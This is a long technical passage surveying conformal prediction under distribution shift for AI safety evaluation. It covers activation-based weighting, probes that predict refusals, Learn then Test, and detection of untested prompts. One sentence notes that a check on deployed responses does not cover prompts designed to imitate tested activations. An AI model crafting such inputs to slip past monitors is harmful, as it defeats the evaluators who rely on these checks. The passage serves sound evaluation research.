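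Their main example uses points in a square, labelled 1 in the upper half and 0 in the lower half. All source points lie in the upper left and lower right quarters, and all target points lie in the other two. Keeping only one coordinate, whether horizontal or vertical, makes the source and target distributions identical. Either coordinate also predicts the source labels perfectly, but in the target population the vertical rule is always right and the horizontal rule is always wrong. Nothing in the labelled source data or the unlabelled target data shows which rule to choose. The two populations don't overlap in this example, so even the full inputs would not be enough to choose between the rules without further assumptions. In the file example the full prompts do overlap, and the representation alone causes the error.

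Johansson and colleagues also bound the target error by three terms. The first is the reweighted source error and the second measures missing overlap, and both are observable. The third measures how much more the information lost by the representation matters in the target than in the source, and it cannot be observed without target labels. In the file example, the first term is 1.5%, the second is zero, and the third accounts for the remaining 24 percentage points.

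*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) gives a lower bound on the combined source and target error. If the representations match but the share of each label differs between the two populations, the errors can't both be small. For an evaluator predicting failures, this means that if the overall failure rate has changed a lot, no predictor based on matching representations can be accurate in both populations.

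The condition can also fail when the prompts stay the same. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) tested eight small language models on four datasets, varying the temperature, which controls the randomness of the output, and the level of quantization, which stores a model's parameters with less precision. Changing these settings could shift the scores on the same tasks, so calibrating and checking under one setting substantially overstated reliability under others. Activation weights would not correct for a new temperature, because temperature affects only how the model picks words from its final probabilities, so the prompt's activations and the weights stay the same. Quantization changes the activations, and a classifier might wrongly detect this as a change in the prompts.

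### Why a richer representation reduces overlap

Keeping more of the activations could help with the file example, because a more detailed representation is less likely to merge prompts with different failure rates. But the added detail also makes tested and deployed prompts easier to tell apart, which makes the weights more uneven.

A simple model shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose that in the test, each of d activations follows an independent Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. After release, each mean is 0.05 higher, which is a shift of only a twentieth of a standard deviation. Let $\delta$ be the vector of these differences, so $\|\delta\|^2 = 0.0025\,d$. The density ratio is

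$$w(z) = \exp\big(\delta \cdot z - \tfrac{1}{2}\|\delta\|^2\big).$$

Its average over the test population is 1, and the average of its square is $\exp(\|\delta\|^2)$. With many tests, the effective sample size as a share of the actual one is therefore

$$\frac{n_{\text{eff}}}{n} \approx \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}_P[w(Z)^2]} = e^{-0.0025\,d}.$$

The table gives this share for 384 dimensions, the size of a small sentence embedding, and for 4,096, the width of one layer in Llama-3.1-8B. It also shows how often the best possible classifier would correctly tell whether a prompt came from testing or deployment, given an equal mix of the two.

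| Dimensions | Effective share of tests | Best classifier's accuracy | Tests needed for an effective sample size of 360 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 384 | 38% | 69% | about 940 |
| 4,096 | 0.004% | 95% | about 10 million |

In 4,096 dimensions, the typical deployed prompt has a weight of about 167, compared with an average of 1 for tested prompts. With 999 tests, it would have about 14% of the total weight. That is more than an alpha of 5%, so its threshold would be infinite.

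This calculation is also original, and real activations will not follow the model exactly, because they are correlated and a change in the prompts may affect only a few directions. If only ten of the 4,096 dimensions shifted, by 0.05 each, the effective share would be above 97%. The evaluator would still need to know which ten dimensions to keep, or have enough data to find them.

D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, studied the same trade-off in medical and social research. Researchers comparing treated and untreated people often adjust for many characteristics, because this makes remaining hidden differences less likely. But with enough characteristics, they can predict almost perfectly who received the treatment, and the two groups stop overlapping. D'Amour and colleagues prove that if the density ratio stays within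 fixed limits, the difference in means between the groups, averaged across characteristics, must be small. For uncorrelated characteristics, the largest permitted difference shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of their number.

Their theorem gives a check on the Gaussian calculation. If the density ratio must stay between 1/9 and 9, and the activations are independent with variance 1, the average difference in means can be at most 0.14 in 384 dimensions and 0.042 in 4,096. A shift of 0.05 in every dimension is therefore within the limit for 384 dimensions but exceeds it for 4,096. D'Amour and colleagues also note that for Gaussian data the ratio has no upper limit unless the two distributions are identical, so coverage bounds that assume a known maximum weight would not apply.

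An evaluator can detect poor overlap without any grades. The evaluator trains a classifier to tell tested prompts from deployed ones, using half of an equal mix of the two, and measures its accuracy A on the other half. If A is at least 75%, the effective share of the tests is at most 2(1 − A), apart from sampling error. At 99% accuracy, 999 tests are equivalent to at most about 20. This bound follows from the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality and can be very loose. In the 4,096-dimensional example, the bound is 11% when the true share is 0.004%.

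A compromise is to compress the activations to the few directions that best predict failure, using a separate set of tested prompts. This discards differences in style or topic that do not affect the score. But it may also discard important differences. In the file example, if only 1% of the tested prompts ask to delete files, a compression method with limited data may discard the difference between listing and deleting. Johansson and colleagues warn that a learned representation may suit the source population better than the target.

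### Weighting by distance between decoder states

*Non-Exchangeable Conformal Language Generation with Nearest Neighbors* (Ulmer, Zerva and Martins, 2024) reports an early test of activation similarity in language models. The goal was to produce sets of possible next tokens (words or pieces of words) that contain the correct token 90% of the time. Such a set could give a translator a short list of continuations, or restrict the tokens from which a model samples.

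1. Run the model on reference texts, giving it the correct words so far at every step. Save the decoder's hidden state, which is a vector of activations, together with a score for the correct next word.
2. For a new word position, find the 100 saved states closest to the current one.
3. Give each neighbour the weight $\exp(-\text{distance}^2/\tau)$, where $\tau$ is a temperature that controls how fast the weights fall. (It is unrelated to the sampling temperature.)
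4. Compute the weighted threshold with a weight of 1 at infinity, and keep the words that fall within it.

The score is the sum of the model's probabilities from the most likely word down to the correct one. The correct word at the new position doesn't have to be known, because the hidden state alone determines the neighbours.

They tested the method on translation into English with two sizes of the M2M100 model, and on English text with two sizes of OPT. For the English text, they calibrated on 10,000 sentences from Wikipedia and tested on 1,000 from web pages. The table compares their method, using squared Euclidean distance, with nucleus sampling, a standard method that keeps the most likely words up to a fixed total probability. Set sizes are shares of the vocabulary.

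| Task and model size (parameters) | Neighbours: coverage | Neighbours: set size | Nucleus: coverage | Nucleus: set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German to English, 400 million | 83.3% | 17% | 92.1% | 48% |
| German to English, 1.2 billion | 88.7% | 25% | 83.4% | 38% |
| Japanese to English, 400 million | 84.7% | 18% | 92.6% | 54% |
| Japanese to English, 1.2 billion | 89.0% | 30% | 79.6% | 42% |
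| English text, 350 million | 94.3% | 17% | 89.1% | 5% |
| English text, 1.3 billion | 95.4% | 20% | 89.5% | 5% |

The neighbour method fell short of its coverage target in all four translation settings and exceeded it on English text. Two other distance measures gave mostly similar results, and their lowest coverage was 82.5%. An earlier conformal method, which groups predictions by the model's uncertainty instead of by similarity, covered over 99% of words, but only by including 88% to 99% of the vocabulary.

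Ulmer and colleagues could not raise translation coverage by adjusting the temperature without making the sets trivially large. One possible reason is that, at an alpha of 10%, the formula puts the whole vocabulary in the set unless the neighbours' weights add up to at least 9. A low temperature concentrates the weight on the closest neighbours but may make the total too small, while a high one weights all 100 neighbours almost equally.

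They also rely on the total variation bound of Barber and colleagues, which requires fixed weights, and their weights aren't fixed. They acknowledge this in a footnote and argue that the bound is still useful in practice. Treating all the inputs as fixed can sometimes solve this problem, but it doesn't work well here because each hidden state depends on the correct words before it. Fixing all the states in a sentence therefore also fixes most of the outcomes. The researchers also tuned the temperature on the calibration data.

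To simulate a shift, Ulmer and colleagues added random noise to the hidden states in translation and to the input embeddings in English text. Coverage stayed close to its target as the noise increased, although the prediction sets for English text grew considerably. Nucleus sampling lost coverage on the noisy English text. The results for the conformal method are encouraging, but random noise is not much like a change from weather queries to file deletions. Ulmer and colleagues caution that other shifts could reduce coverage more, and that nobody can determine in advance whether they will.

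In German translation, the sets tended to be smaller when the model was less certain of the next word, with a rank correlation of −0.14 without noise and −0.45 at the highest noise level. Ulmer and colleagues see this as a strength, because the neighbours provide evidence beyond the model's own probabilities. But an evaluator would need strong evidence that the neighbours are relevant before using the method to set a safety limit, because the limit could get tighter as the model gets less certain.

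### Weights from an external sentence embedding

*Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimates density ratios, rather than distances, from a representation. Its method, DS-CP, needs graded test prompts and a batch of ungraded prompts from the new population.

1. Convert both sets of prompts into sentence embeddings.
2. Train a classifier to tell the two sets apart, and use its odds as the weights $\hat w_i$ of the tested prompts.
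3. Set $\lambda$ equal to the largest of these weights.
4. Compute the weighted threshold with $\lambda$ at infinity in place of the new prompt's own weight.

The algorithm produces one threshold for the whole new population. It never measures the distance to a particular prompt, although the abstract describes weights based on proximity to the new prompt.

Step 4, which replaces the new prompt's estimated ratio with $\lambda$, is the main change from ordinary weighted conformal prediction. In 384 dimensions, that ratio can be so much larger than those of the tested prompts that the threshold is infinite. The replacement usually keeps the threshold finite, but it also removes a useful warning. Suppose the test contained no tool-use prompts, and the classifier gives each of the 999 tested prompts a weight of 0.5 and a new tool-use prompt a weight of 500. The ordinary method places half of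 the total weight at infinity, so its threshold is infinite. DS-CP places only 0.1% there and sets a finite threshold computed entirely from prompts without tool use.

The guarantee therefore has to account for how different the tested prompts are from the new one. Let $\pi_i$ be tested prompt i's share of the total weight, including $\lambda$. Theorem 4.1 states that if $\lambda$ is at least as large as every tested weight, then

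$$\text{coverage} \ge 1-\alpha-\sum_{i=1}^n \mathbb{E}\big[\pi_i\, d_{TV}(\mathbf{S}, \mathbf{S}^i \mid \text{weights})\big].$$

Here $\mathbf{S}$ is the list of all scores, including the new one, and $\mathbf{S}^i$ is the same list with score i and the new score swapped. Conditioning each total variation distance on the weights extends the bound of Barber and colleagues to weights computed from the prompts, by accounting for any information the weights give about the scores.

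Theorem 4.2 replaces the distance between whole lists with a distance between single scores. It assumes that the scores are independent given the embeddings, and that each score depends only on its own prompt's embedding. The loss of coverage is then at most

$$2\sum_{i=1}^n \mathbb{E}\big[\pi_i\, d_{TV}(V_i \mid Z_i,\; V_{n+1} \mid Z_{n+1})\big],$$

where $Z_i$ is the embedding of prompt i.

Theorem 4.3 adds two assumptions. The first is that a given embedding has the same score distribution in tests and in deployment, which is the condition derived above for any representation. The second is smoothness, meaning that the total variation distance between the score distributions at two embeddings is at most L times the distance between the embeddings. Under these assumptions, the loss is at most 2L times the average weighted distance from the tested prompts to the new one.

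In the file example, Theorem 4.3 doesn't apply, because the shared embedding has a failure rate of 1.5% in the test and 25.5% after release. Theorem 4.2 applies if the score records only whether the response failed. The total variation distance is then 24 percentage points, so the theorem allows a loss of up to 48 points. The actual loss is about half that.

The bounds in Theorems 4.2 and 4.3 are also loose when deployment matches testing. Suppose both have the earlier mix of 90% ordinary prompts, which fail 1% of the time, and 10% tool-use prompts, which fail 10% of the time. A tested prompt and a new one are of different kinds 18% of the time, and the distance between the two kinds is 9 points. Theorem 4.2 allows a loss of 2 × 0.18 × 9, or about 3.2 points, although ordinary conformal prediction loses nothing here. The theorems show which embeddings would work well, but they don't give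 an evaluator a number to publish.

Lin and colleagues tested the method on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark that covers many academic and professional subjects. They used 10,000 questions in 17 subjects, each with six possible answers, and treated a change of subject as the shift. They calibrated on one subject and tested on another, for all 272 ordered pairs of subjects. They did this for 16 open models, including versions of Llama 2, Mistral, Qwen and Yi, with a target coverage of 90%.

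Standard conformal prediction's coverage fell well below the 90% target on some pairs for every model, and for several models its median coverage was also below 90%. DS-CP had higher median coverage for every model and fewer severe misses, with modestly larger answer sets. Coverage improved most where standard conformal prediction had done worst and changed little where it had already met the target. The results were similar with two other sentence embeddings, two other classifiers and a different score.

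Lin and colleagues take this pattern as evidence that DS-CP adapts to the shift rather than just enlarging every set. Some of the gain may still come from larger sets alone. When a classifier can easily tell two subjects apart, the weights become uneven and the share of weight at infinity rises, which enlarges the sets even if the wrong questions get the most weight. Lin and colleagues prove that this share lies between $1/(n_{\text{eff}}+1)$ and $1/(\sqrt{n_{\text{eff}}}+1)$, where $n_{\text{eff}}$ is the effective sample size. With about 590 questions per subject, the standard method places 0.2% at infinity. If the effective sample size fell to 25, DS-CP would place between 3.8% and 16.7% there, and anything above 10% puts all six answers in every set. Comparing DS-CP with a version that weights questions equally but keeps the same share at infinity would separate the effect of adapting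 to the shift from the effect of enlarging the sets.

DS-CP computes its weights from the embeddings of all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small separate network that converts text into 384 numbers, rather than from the activations of the tested models. All 16 models therefore get the same weights for a given pair of subjects, even if one fails on long calculations and another on negated questions. The experiment shows that a general measure of meaning can help when the academic subject changes, but not whether a model's own activations would do better or worse.

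Lin and colleagues note that the method depends on the quality of the embedding and the estimated ratio, and that it requires a batch of prompts from the new population. They also note that larger prediction sets under a severe shift do not mean the model has become more reliable. They tested only multiple-choice questions, with standard conformal prediction as the main baseline. Open-ended answers, they say, would need new scores and new ways to check coverage.

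### Evidence on a model's own activations

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have computed conformal weights from a language model's own activations, although a search could have missed one. The closest evidence is Joshi and colleagues' cell-image experiment, in which weights estimated from an image classifier's internal representation removed only a quarter of the coverage error. Other work, such as *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* (2025), predicts a language model's behaviour from its activations and calibrates those predictions, but it uses the activations to compute the scores rather than the weights.

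Meghrazi and Li (2026), in *Backward Conformal Prediction under Covariate Shift*, compare two representations for weighting. In backward conformal prediction, the user fixes the size of the prediction set and the method estimates how often it will miss the true answer. This would suit a doctor who has time to consider only three possible diagnoses. Under a mild condition, their main estimate is the share of the total weight held by tested inputs whose sets missed:

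$$\text{estimated miss rate} = \frac{\sum_i \hat w_i m_i}{\sum_i \hat w_i},$$

where $m_i$ is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise.

This formula explains why a more accurate set of weights can give a worse estimate. In the tool-use example, the correct weights put 55 of 995 units of weight on failures, which gives an estimate of 5.5%. Suppose a classifier gets every weight right except those of the ten failing tool-use prompts, which it sets to 1 instead of 5. It is wrong on only 1% of the prompts, but the estimate drops to 15/955, or 1.6%. Meghrazi and Li saw a similar effect in an experiment with a shift towards harder inputs, where calibrating the classifier's probabilities reduced the average squared error of the weights but made the estimated miss rate less accurate.

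They also derive the bias that remains with unlimited data. One part comes from errors in the estimated ratio. The other comes from the representation and depends on how much more often the sets miss on deployed inputs than on tested inputs with the same representation. In the file example, this difference is the missing 24 points. Adding detail to a representation doesn't always reduce the bias, since errors in a coarser one can happen to cancel.

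The experiments compared weights based on image embeddings with weights based on the classifier's scores for all possible labels, sorted by size. On CIFAR-10-C, a set of artificially corrupted photographs, the score-based weights gave more accurate estimates of the miss rate for both image models and all three set sizes. They also did better on CIFAR-10.1, a newer collection of uncorrupted photographs. A list of ten sorted scores is much simpler than an embedding, so its density ratio is easier to estimate. But the scores can't distinguish clear images from corrupted ones on which the model is equally confident but more often wrong. The estimates still tended to be too low, and on CIFAR-10.1 a simpler method based on the model's confidence predicted the miss rate more accurately.

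These results suggest that a few well-chosen numbers from a model may work better than a full layer of activations. An evaluator who tries either should grade some deployed responses to check the condition. Very few grades are enough to detect a large violation. In the file example, the weights predict a failure rate of 1.5%. If that were correct, the probability of two or more failures among 20 randomly chosen deployed responses would be only about 3.5%. At the true rate of 25.5%, it is about 98%. Detecting smaller violations takes many more grades, and this check covers only the ordinary mix of prompts, not prompts designed to imitate tested activations.

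## Nonconformity scores computed from activations

An evaluator can also compute the nonconformity score from activations, which requires no density ratio. If the data are exchangeable, the conformal guarantee holds for any score fixed before calibration. It therefore holds for an activation-based score if the evaluator chooses the layer and trains any classifier on data separate from the calibration set.

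Using activations can make prediction sets smaller or limits lower at the same coverage (greater efficiency). Suppose a question has ten possible answers and each answer's score is a random number between 0 and 1. With many tests and an alpha of 10%, the threshold is about 0.9, so each answer has a 90% chance of being in the set. The set includes the correct answer 90% of the time, as the guarantee requires, but it contains nine answers on average. A score that separates correct answers from wrong ones could give the same coverage with one or two answers.

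If the mix of inputs changes, the coverage guarantee no longer holds for an activation score, as with any other score. In practice, coverage may fall less with an activation score than with other scores, but only experiments can show this.

### Counting neighbours at every layer

Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, introduced an early score of this kind for image classifiers.

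1. Run the training images through the network and save the activations of each layer, along with the images' labels.
2. For a new image, find the k training images with the most similar activations at each layer.
3. For each candidate label j, count the neighbours that have a different label, and add up the counts over all layers. This total, $s(x,j)$, is the score.
4. Compute the same score for each image in a separate calibration set, using its true label.
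5. Give label j a p-value $p_j$, which is the share of calibration scores that are at least as high as $s(x,j)$.

The method predicts the label with the highest p-value. Papernot and McDaniel call this p-value the prediction's credibility and define the prediction's confidence as 1 minus the second-highest p-value.

An evaluator could adapt the method to predict whether a language model will refuse a prompt. Suppose the method finds the prompt's five nearest neighbours in each of three layers, and the model refused 3, 4 and 5 of them respectively. The score for each outcome is the number of neighbours with the other outcome, so "refuses" scores 2 + 1 + 0 = 3 and "complies" scores 3 + 4 + 5 = 12. Of 19 calibration prompts, six score 3 or more and one scores 12 or more, so the p-values are 6/19 (32%) for "refuses" and 1/19 (5%) for "complies". The method predicts a refusal with 95% confidence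 (one minus the p-value for "complies") but only 32% credibility (the p-value for "refuses").

These p-values are slightly too low for an exact guarantee, because the formula leaves out the new input itself. The standard version adds 1 to both the count and the total, which gives 7/20 and 2/20. The prediction set then contains every label whose p-value is above alpha. With alpha at 10% it contains only "refuses", and at 5% it contains both labels. Papernot and McDaniel used at least 750 calibration images, so the correction would have changed their p-values by at most 0.13 percentage points.

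They tested the method with 75 neighbours per layer on three image datasets: handwritten digits, house numbers and traffic signs. Its accuracy was within 0.3 percentage points of the original network's on all three. When the digit classifier received pictures of letters, average credibility was 6%, while the network's own top probability averaged 33%. When the house-number classifier received pictures of animals and objects, the averages were 15% and 52%.

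This comparison is hard to interpret because the two measures are on different scales. On ordinary images, credibility should average at least about 50% if the p-values are valid, while the network's top probability was nearly always above 80%. Both measures therefore fell sharply on the unfamiliar images. The conformal guarantee limits how often credibility is low on ordinary images (at most 10% should have a credibility of 10% or less), but it doesn't ensure low credibility on unfamiliar ones.

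### Measuring how far the activations are from the correct answer

Teng, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *Predictive Inference with Feature Conformal Prediction*, split a network at one layer. The first part, $\hat f$, turns the input into activations, and the second part, $\hat g$, turns the activations into a prediction. Their score is the smallest change to the activations that would make the network produce the correct answer Y:

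$$s(X,Y) = \inf_{v:\ \hat g(v)=Y} \|v-\hat f(X)\|.$$

The smallest distance from the actual activations to values that produce Y is hard to find exactly, so the search starts at the actual activations and takes a fixed number of gradient steps towards such values. The distance travelled is the score. A candidate answer belongs in the prediction set if the same search, run for that answer, gives a distance no greater than the threshold. The guarantee holds even when the search misses the minimum, because tested and new inputs go through the same procedure.

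A single threshold on the activations can give different inputs different margins on the output. Suppose the threshold is 0.3. If an input's prediction changes by 1 unit for each unit the activations move, its margin is 0.3 on either side. For an input whose prediction changes by 10 units, the margin is 3. An ordinary score based on the prediction error would give both inputs the same margin.

Teng and colleagues prove that their margins are narrower on average under certain conditions, mainly that scores lie closer to their own quantile in activation space than in output space. A conformal threshold has to be high enough for the difficult inputs, which makes the margins too wide for the easy ones, but the excess width is smaller when the scores are similar. Teng and colleagues checked the conditions empirically.

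On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, all the methods achieved the target coverage of 90%. For five of six networks, the method's prediction sets were 4% to 17% smaller than those of the best baseline. For ResNet-50, the average set shrank from 2.57 labels to 2.14. The sixth network, ShuffleNet, showed no improvement. The method also had no advantage when Teng and colleagues used an untrained network, which suggests that the gains come from what the network has learned.

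The gain was much larger on street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset, where the average margin per pixel fell from 40.15 to 1.03 at about the same coverage. But this is weaker evidence for using activations, because the baseline's score was the largest error anywhere in an image, so a single bad pixel could widen the margin for every pixel in every image.

### Tracking information across layers

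In *Beyond Surface Statistics*, Wang, Kuang and colleagues (2026) apply an activation score to question-answering language models. They measure, at every layer, how much more likely a response becomes when the model has seen the question.

Language models normally compute next-word probabilities only from the last layer. Wang and colleagues feed each layer's activations into the same output step, which gives a probability $p_\ell$ for layer $\ell$. For a response y with T tokens to a question x, the information at that layer is

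$$I_\ell = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \frac{p_\ell(y_t \mid y_{<t},\, x)}{p_\ell(y_t \mid y_{<t})},$$

where the denominator comes from running the model without the question. This equals the drop in the response's average negative log-probability, which they call predictive entropy, when the model sees the question. Suppose the response is the single letter B. If the question raises B's probability from 0.1 to 0.5 at one layer, the information there is $\log 5$, or 1.61. If it lowers the probability from 0.4 to 0.2 at another layer, the information is −0.69. The total over these two layers is 0.92.

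The score combines this total with how often the model gives each answer.

1. Sample many responses to the question. For MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark in which most questions have ten options, the number is 50.
2. Add up the information over all layers for each response, and rescale the totals so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1.
3. Average the rescaled totals over the responses that give the same answer.
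4. Take the mean of this average and the answer's share of the responses. The nonconformity score is 1 minus the result.

For example, suppose 30 of 50 responses are B, 15 are C and 5 are A, and the total information for these answers is 0.92, 0.52 and −0.08, which rescales to 1, 0.6 and 0. The scores are 0.2 for B, 0.55 for C and 0.95 for A, so with a threshold of 0.6 the prediction set contains B and C.

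When all 50 responses agree, their totals are identical, so the formula sets the rescaled value to 0 and the answer's score to 0.5. An answer that appears in only 49 of the 50 responses can score 0.01, even though the model is less consistent. The guarantee still holds, but the prediction sets may be larger than necessary unless the software treats unanimous answers separately.

Sampling also limits the method's coverage, because the prediction set can contain only answers that appeared in the sample. If the correct answer is missing from the sample for 12% of questions, the sets will miss it at least 12% of the time, whatever the threshold. Wang and colleagues therefore treat the guarantee as meaningful only for values of alpha above this minimum error rate.

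They tested the score under a shift by calibrating it on one MMLU-Pro subject and applying it to another, using five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They compared it with SConU-Pro, which relies on the model's outputs. The table also includes TriviaQA and CoQA, two benchmarks with open-ended answers, for which the calibration and test questions came from the same dataset.

| Benchmark | Target miscoverage | Miscoverage, SConU-Pro | Miscoverage, layer-wise | Set size, SConU-Pro | Set size, layer-wise |
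|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro across subjects, mean of five models | Not stated | 14.4% | 11.9% | 2.17 | 1.80 |
| TriviaQA, Qwen-2.5-7B | 30% | 21.5% | 19.2% | 2.30 | 1.98 |
| TriviaQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 30% | 20.9% | 18.7% | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| CoQA, Qwen-2.5-7B | 30% | 22.3% | 22.6% | 2.42 | 2.09 |
| CoQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 30% | 22.0% | 22.1% | 2.36 | 2.03 |

Across subjects, the layer-wise score reduced both miscoverage and set size for all five models. The paper doesn't give the target for these averages, but a related chart shows results for targets of 10%, 20% and 30%. The target was probably 10%. When calibration and test questions came from the same mix of subjects, miscoverage averaged 8.7% at a target of 10% and 16.9% at a target of 20%. A change of subject normally raises miscoverage, so an average of 11.9% would be surprisingly low for a target of 20%. If the target was 10%, both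 methods missed it, the layer-wise score by less.

On CoQA, the prediction sets became smaller but missed the correct answer very slightly more often. This was a good trade because miscoverage was still well below the 30% target.

Wang and colleagues state that internal representations do not restore formal validity when the domain changes. They claim that the score ranks answers better, which is an empirical result. Half of the score is how often the model gives an answer, which requires no activations. Comparing the full score with one that uses only this frequency would show how much the activations contribute.

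### Predicting behaviour before the model responds

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input. In *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, Ashok and May train linear probes to predict what a model will do before it writes anything. For Llama-3.1-8B, they use activations from the 18th of 32 layers at the last prompt token. The training labels come from the model's later output, such as whether it refused or whether it followed a required format, so nobody has to label the examples by hand.

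Each probe is calibrated to make a prediction only when its top probability is high enough. Otherwise, the model responds as usual. The probes are measured on consistency, which is how often their predictions match what the model actually did.

The probes predicted refusals with above 90% consistency on three datasets. They made a prediction for 83% of prompts on WildJailbreak, a set of malicious and harmless requests, and for 44% and just over 15% on two sets that mix answerable and unanswerable questions.

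Format errors were harder to predict, especially when the model had to produce JSON. On one of three datasets, the probes made no predictions. On the other two, they made predictions for at least 8% of prompts, and consistency fell as low as 84%, below the 90% target.

In another experiment, the model wrote an explanation before answering a classification question, and the probe predicted the final answer so that the model could skip the explanation. Over 27 datasets, this reduced computation by 65% on average without lowering average accuracy. For multiple-choice and sentiment questions, Ashok and May also tested each dataset with a probe trained and calibrated on the other datasets for the same task. The average reduction was 81%, but accuracy fell by 2.3 percentage points. The 65% and 81% averages cover different tasks, so they aren't strictly comparable. Still, the larger reduction means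 that the probes made confident predictions on more of the questions, which is worrying when the questions come from an unfamiliar dataset.

Accuracy also understates the probes' errors. When a probe mispredicts the model's answer, that answer is more likely to be wrong, so the misprediction often doesn't lower the probe's accuracy. Consistency is the better measure for a safety evaluator, who needs to know whether the probe correctly predicts the model's behaviour.

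The probes did little better than chance at predicting whether the model would answer a multiple-choice question incorrectly, and they were less reliable when the model's output was long. Larger models were easier to predict.

### Why the standard theorem does not cover the probes

Ashok and May describe the probes' predictions as having a provable guarantee, and they cite the theorem for split conformal prediction. But they set the threshold in a different way. They pick the lowest value q for which

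$$\frac{\text{number of correct predictions with top probability at least } q}{\text{number of predictions with top probability at least } q} \ge 0.9$$

on a validation set. This rule aims for 90% precision among the prompts where the probe is confident, whereas the theorem is about coverage over all prompts. When the probe makes no prediction, the prediction set is empty and can't contain the true outcome. A probe that makes predictions for only 15% of prompts therefore has a coverage of at most 15%, however accurate it is.

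The rule also makes no allowance for chance. Suppose a useless probe gives random confidence values and predictions that are right half the time. Its most confident prediction on the validation set has a 50% chance of being correct. If it is, a threshold just below that prediction's probability has 100% precision, based on one prompt, and satisfies the rule. So at least half the time, some threshold for this probe satisfies the rule, but new predictions above that threshold are still right only half the time.

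This problem is smaller when hundreds of validation prompts lie above the threshold, which may have been the case for the refusal probes. It could partly explain the 84% consistency on JSON errors, where the probes made few confident predictions.

### Getting a bound from Learn then Test

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that would provide the missing bound. The method treats each possible threshold as a hypothesis to test. Unlike conformal risk control, it doesn't require the error to fall steadily as the threshold rises, which matters here because the error rate among confident predictions can rise or fall.

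For the probes, the procedure would work as follows.

1. Choose a list of thresholds without looking at the calibration data, and order them from strictest to laxest.
2. At the first threshold, count the calibration prompts for which the probe makes a prediction, m, and the number of wrong predictions among them, e.
3. Compute the p-value $P(\text{Bin}(m,\alpha) \le e)$. This is the chance of seeing so few errors if the true error rate were exactly alpha.
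4. If the p-value is at most $\delta$, certify the threshold and move on to the next one. Otherwise stop.
5. Use any certified threshold, usually the laxest. If there are none, make no predictions.

If the calibration prompts are independent draws from the deployed population, with probability at least $1-\delta$ every certified threshold has an error rate of at most $\alpha$ among its predictions. Testing many thresholds does not weaken this guarantee, because the procedure must certify the earliest bad threshold in the list before it can certify any other bad one, which happens with probability at most $\delta$. Angelopoulos and colleagues call this procedure fixed sequence testing.

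With an alpha of 10% and a $\delta$ of 5%, the test allows at most 12 errors when the probe makes predictions for 200 calibration prompts, while the rule that Ashok and May used would allow 20. Even a probe that makes no errors needs at least 29 predictions to pass. The useless probe has about a 1 in 500 million chance of getting all 29 right.

The order of the list affects the result. If the list starts with the strictest threshold and only ten predictions remain, that threshold fails the test even when all ten are correct, and the procedure stops without certifying anything. In an experiment with 5,000 calibration images from ImageNet, Angelopoulos and colleagues left out thresholds with fewer than 25 predictions. An evaluator could use separate data to choose the starting threshold.

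For safety testing, the evaluator should also change what counts as an error. If 5% of responses are harmful, a probe that always predicts "harmless" is right 95% of the time and passes a test that requires it to be right 90% of the time. A more useful error rate is the share of prompts labeled harmless that get harmful responses, with alpha set well below 5%. At an alpha of 1% and a $\delta$ of 5%, the evaluator needs at least 299 prompts labeled harmless, none with a harmful response.

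### Scores compared with weights

The effect of a shift on a fixed threshold shows how scores and weights differ. Let f(x) be the probability that the score for prompt x exceeds the threshold, and let w(x) be the density ratio. Under covariate shift, the exceedance rate changes by

$$\text{rate after release} - \text{rate in the test} = \text{Cov}_P\big(w(X), f(X)\big).$$

This is the covariance formula for representations, with every prompt weighted equally. Weighting accounts for the covariance by estimating w. A good score reduces the covariance by making f nearly the same for all prompts, so a change in the mix of prompts has little effect.

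In the tool-use example, the shift raised the exceedance rate for raw severity from 1.9% to 5.5%. Suppose the evaluator instead scores each response by its actual severity minus the severity that a probe predicts from the prompt's activations. If exactly 2% of responses to each kind of prompt exceed the threshold, the overall rate stays at 2% for any mix of prompts. If the probe is less accurate and the rates are 1.5% and 6.5%, the shift still raises the overall rate from 2% to 4%.

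Unlike weighting, a score of this kind doesn't require a log of deployed prompts. It also counts all 999 tests equally, whereas weighting reduced the effective sample size to about 360. Each prompt gets its own limit, which weights alone can't provide if all prompts of the same kind have the same weight. But the benefit under a shift depends on how well the probe predicts severity for kinds of prompt that were rare in the test, and the evaluator can check that only by grading more prompts of those kinds.

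Correct weights guarantee coverage for the new mix even when the score is poor, and they show when the test contains too little relevant data. A score alone can't show this, because with equal weights, 999 tests and an alpha of 5%, the threshold is always finite, even for a kind of prompt that never appeared in the test.

An evaluator can use both, because Tibshirani and colleagues' theorem allows any score fixed in advance. But if live tools make the model behave worse on identical prompts, neither the weights nor a severity prediction based on the prompt's activations will change.

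## Detecting untested kinds of input and declining to extend the results

To avoid applying a conformal threshold to untested kinds of prompt, an evaluator must detect those prompts and abstain, which means declining to extend the test results to them. Conformal methods can check for unfamiliar prompts while limiting false alarms. A separate line of work in learning theory limits errors on accepted prompts, but it requires much stronger assumptions.

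### The conformal p-value for one new input

The check needs a score for how unusual a prompt is, such as the distance from its activations to the nearest ones in a separate reference set. Call a prompt ordinary if it comes from the same population as the tested ones. The conformal p-value compares the new prompt's score with the n tested scores:

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \ge s_{\text{new}}\}}{n+1}.$$

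If 7 of 999 tested prompts score at least as high as the new one, p is 8/1,000, or 0.8%. An evaluator who flags prompts with a p-value of 1% or less would flag this one. In general, the rule flags a prompt if at most 9 tested prompts score as high. By the usual rank argument, an ordinary prompt has a 10 in 1,000 chance of this, so the false-alarm rate is 1%. (The credibility value in deep k-nearest neighbours is a p-value of this kind, apart from the added 1s.)

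The score doesn't depend on the response, so the comparison set needs no grades. An evaluator with 999 graded prompts could add 99,000 ungraded ones from the same source, which would lower the smallest possible p-value from 0.1% to 0.001%.

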